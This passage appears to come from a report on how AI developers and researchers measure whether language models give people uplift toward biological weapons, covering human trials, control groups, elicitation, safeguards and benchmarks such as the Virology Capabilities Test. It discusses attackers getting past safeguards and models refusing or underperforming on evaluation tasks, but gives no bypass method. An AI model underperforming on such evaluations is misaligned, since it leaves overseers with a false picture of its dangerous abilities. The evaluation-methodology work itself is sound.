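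The rules forbade the control group to use AI for help with the study, but outside the sessions the researchers had to rely on trust, because firewalls on study devices can't stop someone from using a laptop at home. The temptation may have grown over the eight weeks, because the control participants became more convinced that AI would have helped them. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 said they had occasionally used AI tools, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

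Some of RAND's interviewees suggest an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty and researchers can exclude their data. An amnesty can reveal who used AI and how much, including use at home, which a firewall log won't show. But some participants may still be too embarrassed to confess, so researchers should treat the number who do as a minimum.

Contamination usually makes uplift look smaller than it is. Let p₁ be the success rate with AI, p₀ the rate without it, and c the share of the control group that secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group does. Then:

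- observed control rate = (1 − c)p₀ + c·p₁
- observed risk difference = (1 − c)(p₁ − p₀)

If p₀ is 10%, p₁ is 24% and a quarter of the control group cheats, the control group's success rate is 13.5%. The measured difference falls from 14 percentage points to 10.5, and the risk ratio from 2.4 to about 1.8. If half the group cheats, the ratio falls to 1.4. Spillover has a similar effect, because it also gives the control group some of the benefit of AI.

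This problem could therefore explain a finding of little or no uplift, but probably not a finding of large uplift. Developers tend to cite findings of little or no uplift as reassurance, so readers should check how well the researchers kept AI away from the control group. Contamination also hides harm when AI gives bad advice and makes people do worse.

Researchers who know c can correct for it by dividing the observed difference by 1 − c, which in the example turns 10.5 points back into 14. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of c and assumes that the cheaters gained as much from AI as everyone else. Removing the cheaters can introduce a new bias. It understates uplift if the cheaters were struggling participants, because the remaining control group is stronger, and overstates uplift if they were the most resourceful. The safest practice is to report the results with and without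 the cheaters, and to say how many there were.

Strict blocking can also distort the comparison in the other direction. In the real world, someone working without AI can ask strangers for help on a forum, but Active Site's participants could not. The people with AI lost this option too, but they could ask a model instead, so the ban may have hurt the control group more.

### When few people work without AI

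An AI-free control group becomes harder to interpret as AI becomes part of ordinary work, because taking AI away for a trial doesn't restore the habits people had before it existed. Liu and colleagues found that people who lost an AI assistant did worse than people who never had one, so a control group of habitual AI users may perform worse than similar people would have in 2021. That would exaggerate the total effect of AI.

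Recruitment also changes, because some software developers already refuse to work without AI, and those who agree may be unusually good at working without it. That would push the estimate the other way, toward less uplift. The same would happen if more people who have come to depend on AI cheated by using it when assigned to work without it. Researchers can't assume that these errors cancel out.

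One alternative is to estimate the no-AI baseline from history. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this using the frequency of past events, case studies and expert judgment. The approach suits common crimes such as cyberattacks better than biological attacks, which have been so rare that the estimate would depend mostly on expert judgment.

Researchers could also reuse control-group results from earlier trials, as long as the task, the kind of participant and the time limit stay the same. Anthropic's two virus trials did not meet this condition because their time limits differed.

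A downloadable model could link the results of old and new trials, because researchers can keep an exact copy that no company can update or withdraw. Suppose an earlier trial found that people with this model succeeded twice as often as people without AI, and a new trial finds that people with a newer model succeed 1.2 times as often as people with the old one. Multiplying the two gives an estimate that people with the newer model succeed 2.4 times as often as people without AI, and the new trial doesn't need a control group without AI. But the estimate carries the uncertainty of both trials. People also get better at using AI, so those given the old model in the new trial may do better than those given it in the earlier one, and the estimate would then understate the total effect.

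## Choosing the participants and how they use the model

Researchers can't recruit people who plan to make a weapon, so every trial of dangerous skills uses stand-ins. In interviews, practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that the stand-ins are usually students, professionals or domain experts, and warned that these participants' motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from an attacker's. The measured uplift also depends on how well participants use the model and which version of it they get.

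### Who can stand in for an attacker

Students can represent educated people with no laboratory practice. For Active Site's trial, Hong and colleagues recruited Boston-area adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of the participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. They roughly match the "basic technical background" in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, but have more scientific training than the general public.

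Novices in the same study can have very different backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues gave their written and multiple-choice tasks to ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, and their coding tasks to 47 people with technical training who could program in Python. If AI helped more on one kind of task than the other, the participants' backgrounds could explain some of the difference.

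Contractors are another common choice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a weapons-planning trial in which Anthropic used contractors from SepalAI and Mercor, two firms that supply workers for AI projects. People who do this work may already be good at getting answers from chatbots, which would make them better stand-ins for an attacker fluent in AI than for a first-time user. But readers can't tell from the firm's name alone how much biology the contractors know.

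Biologists with doctorates can stand in for trained members of an organized group or a state program, although a doctorate doesn't make someone an expert in every part of biology. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) expect an expert from a neighboring field to use AI to fill gaps in knowledge, and an expert in the field itself to gain mostly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Specialists are expensive to recruit. One of RAND's interviewees, who studied AI in legal work, recruited law students because practicing lawyers cost too much.

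Trial participants can't represent some attackers well. An insider's main advantage is access to a laboratory and a way around its checks, and a trial that gives everyone the same laboratory can't measure that. States have staff, equipment and private data that participants lack. Chan and colleagues think AI may improve states' capabilities proportionally less than other attackers', but that even a modest improvement could matter more for a state.

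The conditions of a trial differ from the real case too:

- **Motive and pay.** Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Most of those who did the written tasks for Zhang and colleagues were staff on hourly pay with no reward for good results. The researchers give this as a reason to trust that the control group didn't cheat, but it is also a reason to doubt that anyone tried as hard as an attacker would.
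- **Teamwork.** Active Site's participants worked alone, whereas a real group can divide the work by skill. In a trial of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, an expert in operations and an experienced AI user. This is more realistic, but five teams produce only five plans to compare, even though the trial needs 15 people.
- **Time.** The Active Site sessions added up to 156 hours, and the rules forbade studying for the tasks at home. An attacker may have years.

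Trials also make some things easier. Participants don't have to hide what they buy or worry about arrest, and Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory.

These differences affect how many people succeed, but their effect on uplift is harder to predict. A determined person would do better with or without AI. If determination helps more without AI, because people keep searching until they find the answer, a trial with less determined participants overstates the uplift for an attacker. The trial understates it if determination helps more with AI, because people keep questioning the model until it gives a useful answer.

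### Novices or experts?

People disagree about whether trials should concentrate on novices or experts. The argument for novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose a country of 300 million people has 200,000 with doctorates in biology, and one person in a million would try to cause mass death. That gives about 300 attackers without a doctorate and 0.2 with one. Even if AI raised the experts' chance of success from zero to 100%, it would add only 0.2 expected successes. Raising the novices' chance by 0.07 percentage points, or one in 1,500, would add as many. Active Site's trial had about 77 people in each group, far too few to detect a change that small.

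That calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack, and that novices get some usable help. There is some historical reason to doubt the first assumption. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate training in science, and US investigators blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on a senior biodefense researcher. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that some attackers have scientific training.

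Under the second assumption, as models improve, they should enable people with partial expertise to cause serious harm before they enable novices to do so. Someone who can do nine of ten steps needs help with only one, while someone who can do two needs help with eight. Experts also ask better questions and notice more of the model's mistakes. A developer that waits for novices to succeed could therefore keep releasing stronger models long after they had become dangerous when used by trained people.

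One argument for focusing on novices is that many experts already know how to do dangerous work and have somewhere to do it, so AI may save them time without changing whether they succeed. This is a good argument for specialists working in their own field, but a weaker one for a chemist who wants to work with microbes or a biologist stuck on one step.

Both arguments can be right, because they apply at different levels of model capability. If a model can get novices through the whole task, novices probably account for most of the risk because there are so many of them. Before that point, trials with trained people give earlier warning, and a null result among novices is weak evidence about anyone else. People between novices and experts, such as biology graduates who use AI well, may be the most important to test now. They are more numerous than experts and better able than novices to check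 an answer. Chan and colleagues think people with basic university training may gain more than novices for this reason, and recommend reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise.

There is little evidence on how uplift changes with participants' training. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic writes that the model provided more capability to users with more expertise and better elicitation, but it based this judgment on several exercises, not a randomized comparison. Hong and colleagues tested whether prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on one laboratory task and found no sign that it did. But all their participants were novices, so the range of experience was narrow.

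The published controlled trials of physical laboratory work appear to have tested novices, not experts. One reason is that experts vary so much. A biologist three years past a doctorate and a professor with 20 years in virology are both experts, and a small trial could easily put more of the stronger experts in one group.

A crossover trial would reduce this problem. Each expert would do one task with AI and a different task of similar difficulty without it, and half would use AI first. Comparing each person with themselves removes most of the variation between people. If scores vary equally on the two tasks and have a correlation of ρ, a crossover trial needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as an equally precise trial with two separate groups. With ρ = 0.6, a crossover trial with 20 experts would be as precise as a two-group trial with 100.

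Crossover trials have their own bias, though. Alternating whether participants work with or without AI first cancels out the effects of practice and fatigue, but not the aftereffects of using AI. If experts persist less after losing an AI assistant, as the people Liu and colleagues tested did, those who use AI first will do worse on the second task, which they do without it, and the trial will overstate uplift.

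### Getting the best help from the model

Elicitation means getting the best help a model can give, through prompting, tools, time and practice. One of RAND's interviewees expects little uplift for someone who has never used generative AI, but thinks the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

Before assigning participants to groups, Active Site trained them all for four hours in prompting, reading documents with AI and using it to analyze images. Even so, 40% of those given AI never uploaded an image, although a model can comment on a photograph of cells or an unfamiliar machine. Individual use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process).

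Participants who used AI more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task for which Hong and colleagues tested this. This doesn't rule out a benefit from heavier use, because the study didn't assign how much people used AI, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. Testing whether better elicitation helps would require a trial that randomly gives some participants more training than others.

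The study by Zhang and colleagues gives stronger evidence of poor elicitation, because the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI averaged 0.25 and the best model alone scored 0.49. Most participants said they tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring is a good strategy when the model is usually right and the task ends with an answer, but it is riskier in a laboratory, where a novice may not notice a mistake until weeks of work have failed.

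Researchers can also pair participants with people who are skilled at using AI. In one version of its crop-protection exercise, Anthropic paired each of six PhD biologists with an expert in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours with Mythos 5. Such a pair comes closer to showing what the model can contribute than a biologist working alone. But it represents an attacker who is skilled with AI or can recruit someone who is, so the result may not apply to a person without that skill or help.

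The time participants are given also affects how much uplift a study measures. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, scores with AI rose over time on most tests while the control group's barely changed, so a shorter study would have measured less uplift.

Several models together may give more help than one. The Active Site trial and Zhang and colleagues' study both let participants use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and compare the answers. This setup is closer to what an attacker could do, but researchers can't attribute the uplift to any one company's model. A developer deciding whether to release its own model needs a trial of that model, while a government worried about total risk learns more from a trial that allows several.

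Poor elicitation can also affect tests in which no human uses the model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that Anthropic gave human participants 2 to 10 times the resources it gave the model in a task on designing RNA sequences.

How much elicitation a trial needs depends on the question researchers want to answer. To find out what people get from AI today, they should recruit people with ordinary skills and let them work as they normally do. To find out what a release could enable over the next few years, they need trained users, because people will improve with practice. One interviewee complains that studies often confuse these two questions. Either way, researchers should measure participants' skill with AI and balance it between the groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for this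 from the start and recruiting enough participants to see whether uplift differs by skill.

### Safeguards, refusals and updates

A trial of a guarded model estimates what people get from the product as its developer released it. A trial of an unguarded model estimates what they could get if the safeguards failed. Suppose the unguarded model raises an attacker's chance of success by u percentage points, the guarded model raises it by g, and a share j of attackers gets past the safeguards. The average uplift is then:

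- average uplift = j·u + (1 − j)·g

If u is 14 points, g is 1 point and one attacker in ten gets past the safeguards, the average is 2.3 points. If half get past, it is 7.5 points. A trial of the unguarded model estimates u but not j, the share of attackers who get past. The result of a trial of the guarded model combines all three. Its participants may also be much worse at getting past safeguards than a determined attacker, who can also copy a method that someone else has published.

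For the same reason, a null result with a guarded model is ambiguous. The model may have lacked the knowledge, or it may have refused to share it. The difference matters a great deal if someone later steals the model. Anthropic writes in the Mythos 5 card that a highly sophisticated state actor making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unguarded biological capabilities. The relevant trial for such an actor is one that uses the unguarded model.

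Safeguards can also change which model a participant is using. Anthropic set up the public version of Claude Fable 5 to pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a different model, Opus 5. A biology trial of the public version would therefore partly measure Opus 5.

Active Site switched off the safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, on all the models in its trial. Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards on and report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. They infer this from what participants wrote, so the figure may include people who never asked for anything the model would refuse. It is some evidence that the safeguards were weak on the study's tasks, but it isn't an estimate of j for people attempting an attack.

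A model may still refuse some requests after its safeguards are removed. The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic used in its human trials sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic judged that this didn't significantly affect its conclusions. It didn't directly compare this earlier version with the final model, but expected their dangerous abilities to be similar.

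A model can also change during a trial. One interviewee was designing a cybersecurity study when a public model began refusing more requests, though its name stayed the same, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. If some participants use the old version and others use the new one, they receive different treatments, and the average result may not describe the effect of either version. If everyone gets the update at once, the comparison between people with and without AI can still be fair, but it measures the effect of a model that changed partway through the trial.

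Active Site deliberately added new models during its eight-week trial, giving participants GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their study, but only 11% of participants used it, and they found no significant effect on the results. Adding models partway through reflects real use, because people can switch to newer models, but it also makes it harder to tell which models produced the result.

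Researchers can avoid unplanned changes to the model by asking the developer to keep one version available for the whole trial, or by using a downloadable model. The fixed version will still become outdated. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models.

### Participants know whether they have AI

Participants in an uplift study know which group they are in, because a chatbot has no equivalent of the dummy pill that a control group can take in a drug trial. What they expect from AI can then change how they work, which is called an expectancy effect. People with AI may work with more confidence, or check less because they trust the answers. People without it may give up early because they think they are at a disadvantage, or try harder to prove they don't need it. The effect could make uplift look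 larger or smaller.

Expectations can also shift during a long trial. Between the second and eighth weeks of Active Site's trial, the control group's faith in AI grew, while participants with access to AI came to think it helped them less. A survey given only at the start would have missed both changes.

This is a flaw if the researchers want to measure how good the model's advice is, but not if they want to estimate what AI access does to people. A real attacker also knows whether they have AI, so that estimate should include the effect of confidence.

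Researchers can at least keep expectations from affecting the scoring. Active Site gave participants code names, and two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected their samples and mixed the groups together. This works well for tubes of cells but is harder with written answers, because graders may recognize AI's style. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers from people with AI were about 38 words longer on average and more often contained step-by-step lists. A grader who expects AI to help could favor such answers without knowing who wrote them.

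### Nine problems that practitioners report

In a 2026 RAND study, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 uplift studies. Six of the studies dealt mainly with biology, and others covered fields such as software, cybersecurity and medicine. All but one were randomized trials. The number of participants ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

The researchers identified nine challenges and sorted them by what each puts in doubt. Three of the nine appear twice:

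| What is in doubt | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Whether the trial measures the right thing (construct validity) | Tasks that cover only some routes to harm; choice of control group; changes to the model during the trial |
| Whether it credits the right cause (internal validity) | Differences in skill with AI; changes to the model during the trial; contamination and spillover; expectancy effects |
| Whether the result carries over to other people and settings (external validity) | Recruiting the right people; differences in skill with AI; expectancy effects; poor documentation; interpreting results across models and over time |

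Skill with AI appears twice because it can cause two errors. If one group has more skilled users, the measured difference may come from their skill rather than from AI. If both groups are equally unskilled, the comparison is fair, but the result may not apply to a skilled attacker.

Even with the right participants, a trial can test only a few routes to harm. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Another said developers' reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in detail. A trial is also harder to rerun for a new model than a benchmark is, because researchers have to recruit a new group of people.

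The nine challenges come from practitioners' experience, and the study did not measure how often each one spoils a trial. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked at an AI company. The study is therefore better evidence about academic and independent research than about the trials developers run. It also leaves out statistical problems, such as samples that are too small, because the interviewees talked mainly about design and interpretation.

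*Principles and Guidelines* offers a practical test of whether a claim goes further than its trial. The claim's five parts, the uncertainty and the study period should all fit into one sentence. For Active Site, that sentence would have to specify novices around Boston who used mid-2025 models without safety classifiers for eight weeks, compared with novices who had the internet but no AI. A claim about trained biologists or late-2026 models would need other evidence.

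## Why a benchmark score is not a measure of uplift

A trial with people can take months, and a developer may release several models in that time. A capability benchmark, which tests the model without a human user, is much quicker, so developers rely on benchmarks for much of their evidence about biological risk.

### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity research group SecureBio, is one of the most widely used biology benchmarks. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, mostly about why an experiment has gone wrong, and many include an image. The questions cover methods that could be used for either medicine or weapons, but leave out openly hazardous material. The question writers tried to choose problems that people couldn't solve by searching the internet.

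Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. This rule makes scores look low and the gaps between them look large. Suppose every question had six statements and a test-taker judged each one independently. Guessing would score 1 in 64, or 1.6%. Someone who judged 78% of the statements correctly would score about 23%, and someone who judged 91% correctly would score about 57%. The second score is about 2.5 times the first, even though the second person judged only about 1.2 times as many statements correctly.

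Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to any resource except language models and colleagues. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them. A year later, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. Experts usually answer only some of the questions, so the models are compared with each expert on a different set of questions.

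| Model | Score | Questions | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | With images | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 52.0% | All 322 | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | With images | Anthropic |
| Beam | 52% | 107 without images | Reflection AI |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.4% | 107 without images | Reflection AI |

The first three scores come from tests in the first half of 2026. The last two come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), which used a newer version of the test. Experts scored 21.1% on its text-only questions.

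The table does not reliably show which model knows the most virology, because the companies tested models under different conditions. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives models search tools on knowledge tests and reports the highest score among several versions of a model. Reflection AI gave the models no tools and averaged three runs. Every model in the table still scored at least twice as high as the experts, a gap too large for these differences to explain.

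### What the score leaves out

Most obviously, a benchmark tests the model without a user. Its questions describe the problem fully and list the possible answers, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it to the model, and decide whether to trust the reply. A model can do well on the benchmark without being much help to the novice.

A benchmark also doesn't measure what a novice could do without the model, which is the baseline for measuring the novice's uplift. The experts' score only shows what trained people can do. One part of LAB-Bench, another common biology benchmark, asks models to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. As Ho and Berg point out, an attacker could look up the correct protocol, so a model that finds the error may be giving no help that the attacker needs.

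A multiple-choice test also doesn't involve physical work. Some sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons argue that the main obstacle is skill that comes only with practice, or access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg think the first objection may be somewhat overstated, because virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and some unwritten laboratory knowledge can be put into words. In response to the second, they say that many people already have access to laboratories. But they accept that existing benchmarks can't settle either question.

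Finally, a benchmark score is an average over separate questions, whereas making a weapon requires a person to complete a series of tasks. The same score of 57% could come from a model that is moderately useful at every step, or from one that is excellent at most steps but useless at a step nobody can skip.

In Reflection AI's own results, Beam scored more than twice as high as the experts on the VCT questions. But when ten novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known virus with Beam's help, nine scored zero. Refusals may explain some of this, because Beam declined about 65% of the high-risk requests in a separate test. They probably don't explain all of it, since eight of the ten novices who used Kimi K3, which refused far fewer such requests, also scored zero.

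### Why a low score is more informative than a high one

If a model can't answer basic questions about virology, it probably can't guide a novice through difficult virology. A low score is therefore evidence against uplift, but a high score is harder to interpret because a model that has the knowledge may still fail to help anyone use it. For this reason, Ho and Berg call a good result on these tests "highly ambiguous".

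Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model gives dangerous help. Suppose also that 95% of dangerous models would score high on a benchmark, but only 20% of harmless ones would. A low score then reduces the developer's estimate to about 3%, and a high score raises it to 67%. Now suppose that models improve until 90% of the harmless ones score high too. A high score then raises the estimate only to 31%, and the developer can expect to learn just as little from the next model's score.

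A low score is reassuring only if the model attempted the questions. When SecureBio tested Claude Opus 4 on a similar benchmark about human pathogens, the model refused more than 90% of the questions. If graders had counted those refusals as wrong answers, the model would have scored low regardless of its ability. Formatting errors can also lower a score. Reflection AI noticed that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the scoring software treat those answers as missing. A low score also rules out only help that depends on the knowledge tested. A model that scores poorly on virology questions might still help someone obtain equipment.

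A benchmark can stop being useful for ruling out danger long before it is "saturated", meaning that models score close to the maximum. Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%, and Mythos Preview scored more than twice that. Even the best models still get many questions wrong, so the test can show which ones know more virology, but it can no longer help rule out danger by showing that they score below Anthropic's threshold.

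Anthropic accepts this reasoning for a different set of tests, on AI research. It writes that failing those tests used to show that a model lacked abilities needed to greatly speed up research. Recent models pass, so the tests no longer provide that reassurance. Anthropic has also dropped the chemical and biological tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had saturated. It kept the VCT, which also appears in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

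### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

In June 2025, Ho and Berg looked at what eight AI developers had published about their biological risk tests. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found no published tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

The three most common benchmarks were the VCT, LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg considered the VCT by far the most informative, because it asks about practical problems that matter for working with viruses. Many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy reminded them of a science quiz. The Proxy was designed partly to help developers remove hazardous knowledge from models, which doesn't require realistic laboratory problems.

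Models had largely saturated the other two by then, and they already outscored experts on the VCT. Ho and Berg concluded that the developers' tests didn't provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but didn't rule it out either. They still saw advantages in benchmarks, because outsiders can compare scores across companies and over time, and can usually read sample questions to see what a score means. Outsiders couldn't do either with most of the unpublished tests.

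Developers can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one. Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, on a task in which models analyze and design RNA sequences. The data are unpublished, so models can't have seen the answers in training, and 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field have attempted the task. Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of those people but below the best. The test can still rule out some abilities, though Anthropic considers success on it necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences.

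When automated tests can't provide reassurance, developers have to rely more on expert judgment, as Anthropic did for its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges developers to build new automated tests. These would be faster and less subjective than expert judgment, but each would stop being reassuring once models passed it.

### Giving the benchmark to people

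A more direct way to learn whether benchmark knowledge helps people is to have them answer the questions with and without AI. Zhang and colleagues from SecureBio, the data company Scale AI and two universities published such a study in February 2026, with 57 novices and eight sets of tasks.

Ten people without a science background worked on six question sets for two months, alternating between working with AI and working with only the internet. The sets included the VCT, LAB-Bench, SecureBio's tests on human pathogens and molecular biology, and Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects. Participants had up to 90 minutes for most questions and up to six hours for the longest.

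The researchers randomly assigned the 47 programmers to work with or without AI on longer computer tasks, usually one each. Some designed DNA fragments or wrote code for laboratory robots. Others spent up to 13 hours on a virology design problem in several parts.

Overall, the researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The effect varied widely between tasks:

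| Task | Average score without AI | Average score with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human pathogens test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| DNA fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

Experts had taken four of the benchmarks without AI, and novices with AI outscored them on three. On the human pathogens test, for example, the novices averaged 41% and the experts 31%. The experts scored higher in molecular biology, 33% to 25%.

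Yet the best models alone often outscored the novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, for example, the best model scored 61% and the novices 42%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where the novices scored 28% and the best model 21%. The researchers suggest that working back and forth with a model may help more on less structured questions.

AI also made novices more confident, sometimes too confident. Among those who said they were 100% sure, people with AI scored about 45% on average, and people without it scored about 35%.

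### Testing the 4.16 figure

The paper describes 4.16 as a ratio of accuracy in its summary but labels the confidence interval an odds ratio. The adjusted figures fit an odds ratio better, because accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.5 times as high. That is a gain of about 12 percentage points, and people with AI still got most answers wrong, as *Novice Uplift*, a critical blog post written with AI help, also points out.

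The all-or-nothing scoring also inflates the ratio. If every VCT question had six statements judged independently, the rise from 5.1% to 27.7% would correspond to judging 81% of the statements correctly with AI and 61% without it. That is still a substantial improvement, but the ratio is 1.3 rather than 5.4. People with AI also did better when the researchers counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, so the benefit is not just a product of the all-or-nothing scoring.

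The ten people who answered the question sets switched between working with and without AI by a fixed rule rather than at random, so they could predict whether they would have AI for the next task. Because each person worked both ways, differences in general ability can't explain the result. But the results for six of the eight task sets depend on how those ten people used AI, and another ten might have used it much better or worse. The paper also lists only one participant per task for Humanity's Last Exam, so that exam's scores with and without AI may come from different questions.

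Some answers were available online, and a few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted in full. The researchers stopped using Humanity's Last Exam early, and for LAB-Bench they asked participants not to look at the answers. Both groups could search the internet, so it is unclear whether the online answers raised or lowered the measured uplift. Some participants may have found answers to Humanity's Last Exam, which weakens the suggestion that people and models worked especially well together on it. The largest gains in the table came from other tests, so this problem can't explain the main finding.

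The comparison with experts is also unequal, because novices had up to 90 minutes for a question that experts had to answer in 15 to 30. More time might have helped the experts, although it did little for novices without AI.

One exception was the long virology problem, on which AI made no significant difference. The researchers had given all participants the published paper the problem was based on, and they suspect this meant participants had to read the paper rather than search for information. If so, much of AI's benefit on other tasks may come from finding the right information, and an attacker who already has a good source would gain less. The evidence is thin, because only about 15 people did the problem, and the instructions accidentally left out part of what they had to write.

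*Novice Uplift* argues that most of the other tasks were too harmless to reveal much about bioweapons, so it is unsurprising that few participants reported trouble with safeguards. This goes too far, since Claude Opus 4 refused nearly all of the human pathogens test when SecureBio ran it. The study included users and a no-AI baseline, which an ordinary benchmark lacks, but it still measured only answers to questions and computer work. It left out the physical work and most of the chain of steps toward a bioweapon. Active Site's laboratory trial, in which novices used models from the same period, found no significant advantage on its most demanding measure.

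### When a benchmark could stand in for a trial

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a standard measure called "harmful capability uplift". They would test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model on the same task. If the average scores are H, A and HA, then:

- uplift ratio U = HA / H
- synergy ratio S = HA / max(H, A)

U shows whether the model helps people, and S shows whether people and the model together do better than either does alone. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices using models scored 42% on LAB-Bench and the best model alone scored 61%, so S was about 0.7. The novices would have scored higher by handing the questions to the best model.

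The proposal makes developers report all three results, which would prevent some confusion. But U has weaknesses as a main measure. It doesn't allow comparisons between tasks with different kinds of scores, although Vaccaro and colleagues say it does. In the VCT example, the same answers could give a ratio of 5.4 or 1.3 depending on the scoring rule. An infinite U, where nobody succeeds without AI, can also easily occur by chance in a small trial, yet they treat it as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. If 2% of people can do a task unaided, there is an 82% chance that all ten people in a control group will fail, and a single success with AI would then make U infinite.

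Their most practical suggestion is to use past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would fit a regression:

- U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β measures how much the predicted uplift changes with that score. A developer could then estimate uplift for a minor update within hours. The developer would run human trials only as spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit.

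Too few trials exist at present to fit such a formula well. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public studies of harmful tasks, four of which report no uplift figure. The published figures are also noisy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an uplift of 2.1 in one of Anthropic's weapons-planning trials and 1.5 in a later one. That difference is larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, which had an uplift of 1.7 in the later trial. A formula fitted to such data might mostly capture differences between trials.

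Even with more trials, researchers would struggle to tell which ability helps people, because newer models tend to score higher on almost every benchmark. A saturated benchmark also wouldn't show further improvement. On two automated virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, barely above Claude Opus 4.6's 0.79 and 0.91. Yet biologists who used Mythos Preview wrote better virus protocols on average than those who used Opus 4.6.

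A benchmark is a more credible substitute for a trial when researchers use it to compare a new model with one they have already tested on people. Suppose a trial finds that novices still fail at a task with a model that scores 57% on an unsaturated benchmark. An update that scores 55% probably doesn't need its own trial, but a model that scores 70% does. The trial gives developers a new threshold below which a score is reassuring, based on what people did with a model instead of how experts scored. It applies only to the same task, similar users and similar tools. Even then, an update with the same score might explain things more clearly to a novice, so developers would still need to repeat the trial from time to time.

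## Trials that grade written plans

When AI developers test a model with people, they usually ask participants to write a plan or protocol for a dangerous task. Experts score the plan, but nobody carries it out. These trials cost far less than laboratory work and can cover parts of a weapons project that no laboratory would permit. However, they rely on the score as a proxy for success, and nobody can check whether the plan would work.

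### The two studies of 2024

In January 2024, RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. Twelve teams of three played malicious groups planning a biological attack, and each person could spend up to 80 hours on it over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had a language model, with four using one model and four using another. Experts scored how workable each plan was.

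The scores did not differ significantly. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. Every plan had serious flaws. With only four teams per group, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The teams also used public versions of the models, whose refusals hindered them. The result is therefore better evidence of what the chatbots of 2023 offered an ordinary user than of what they could offer someone who had removed the safeguards.

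OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published a few days later, describes a trial of GPT-4 in enough detail for readers to follow it from recruitment to scoring.

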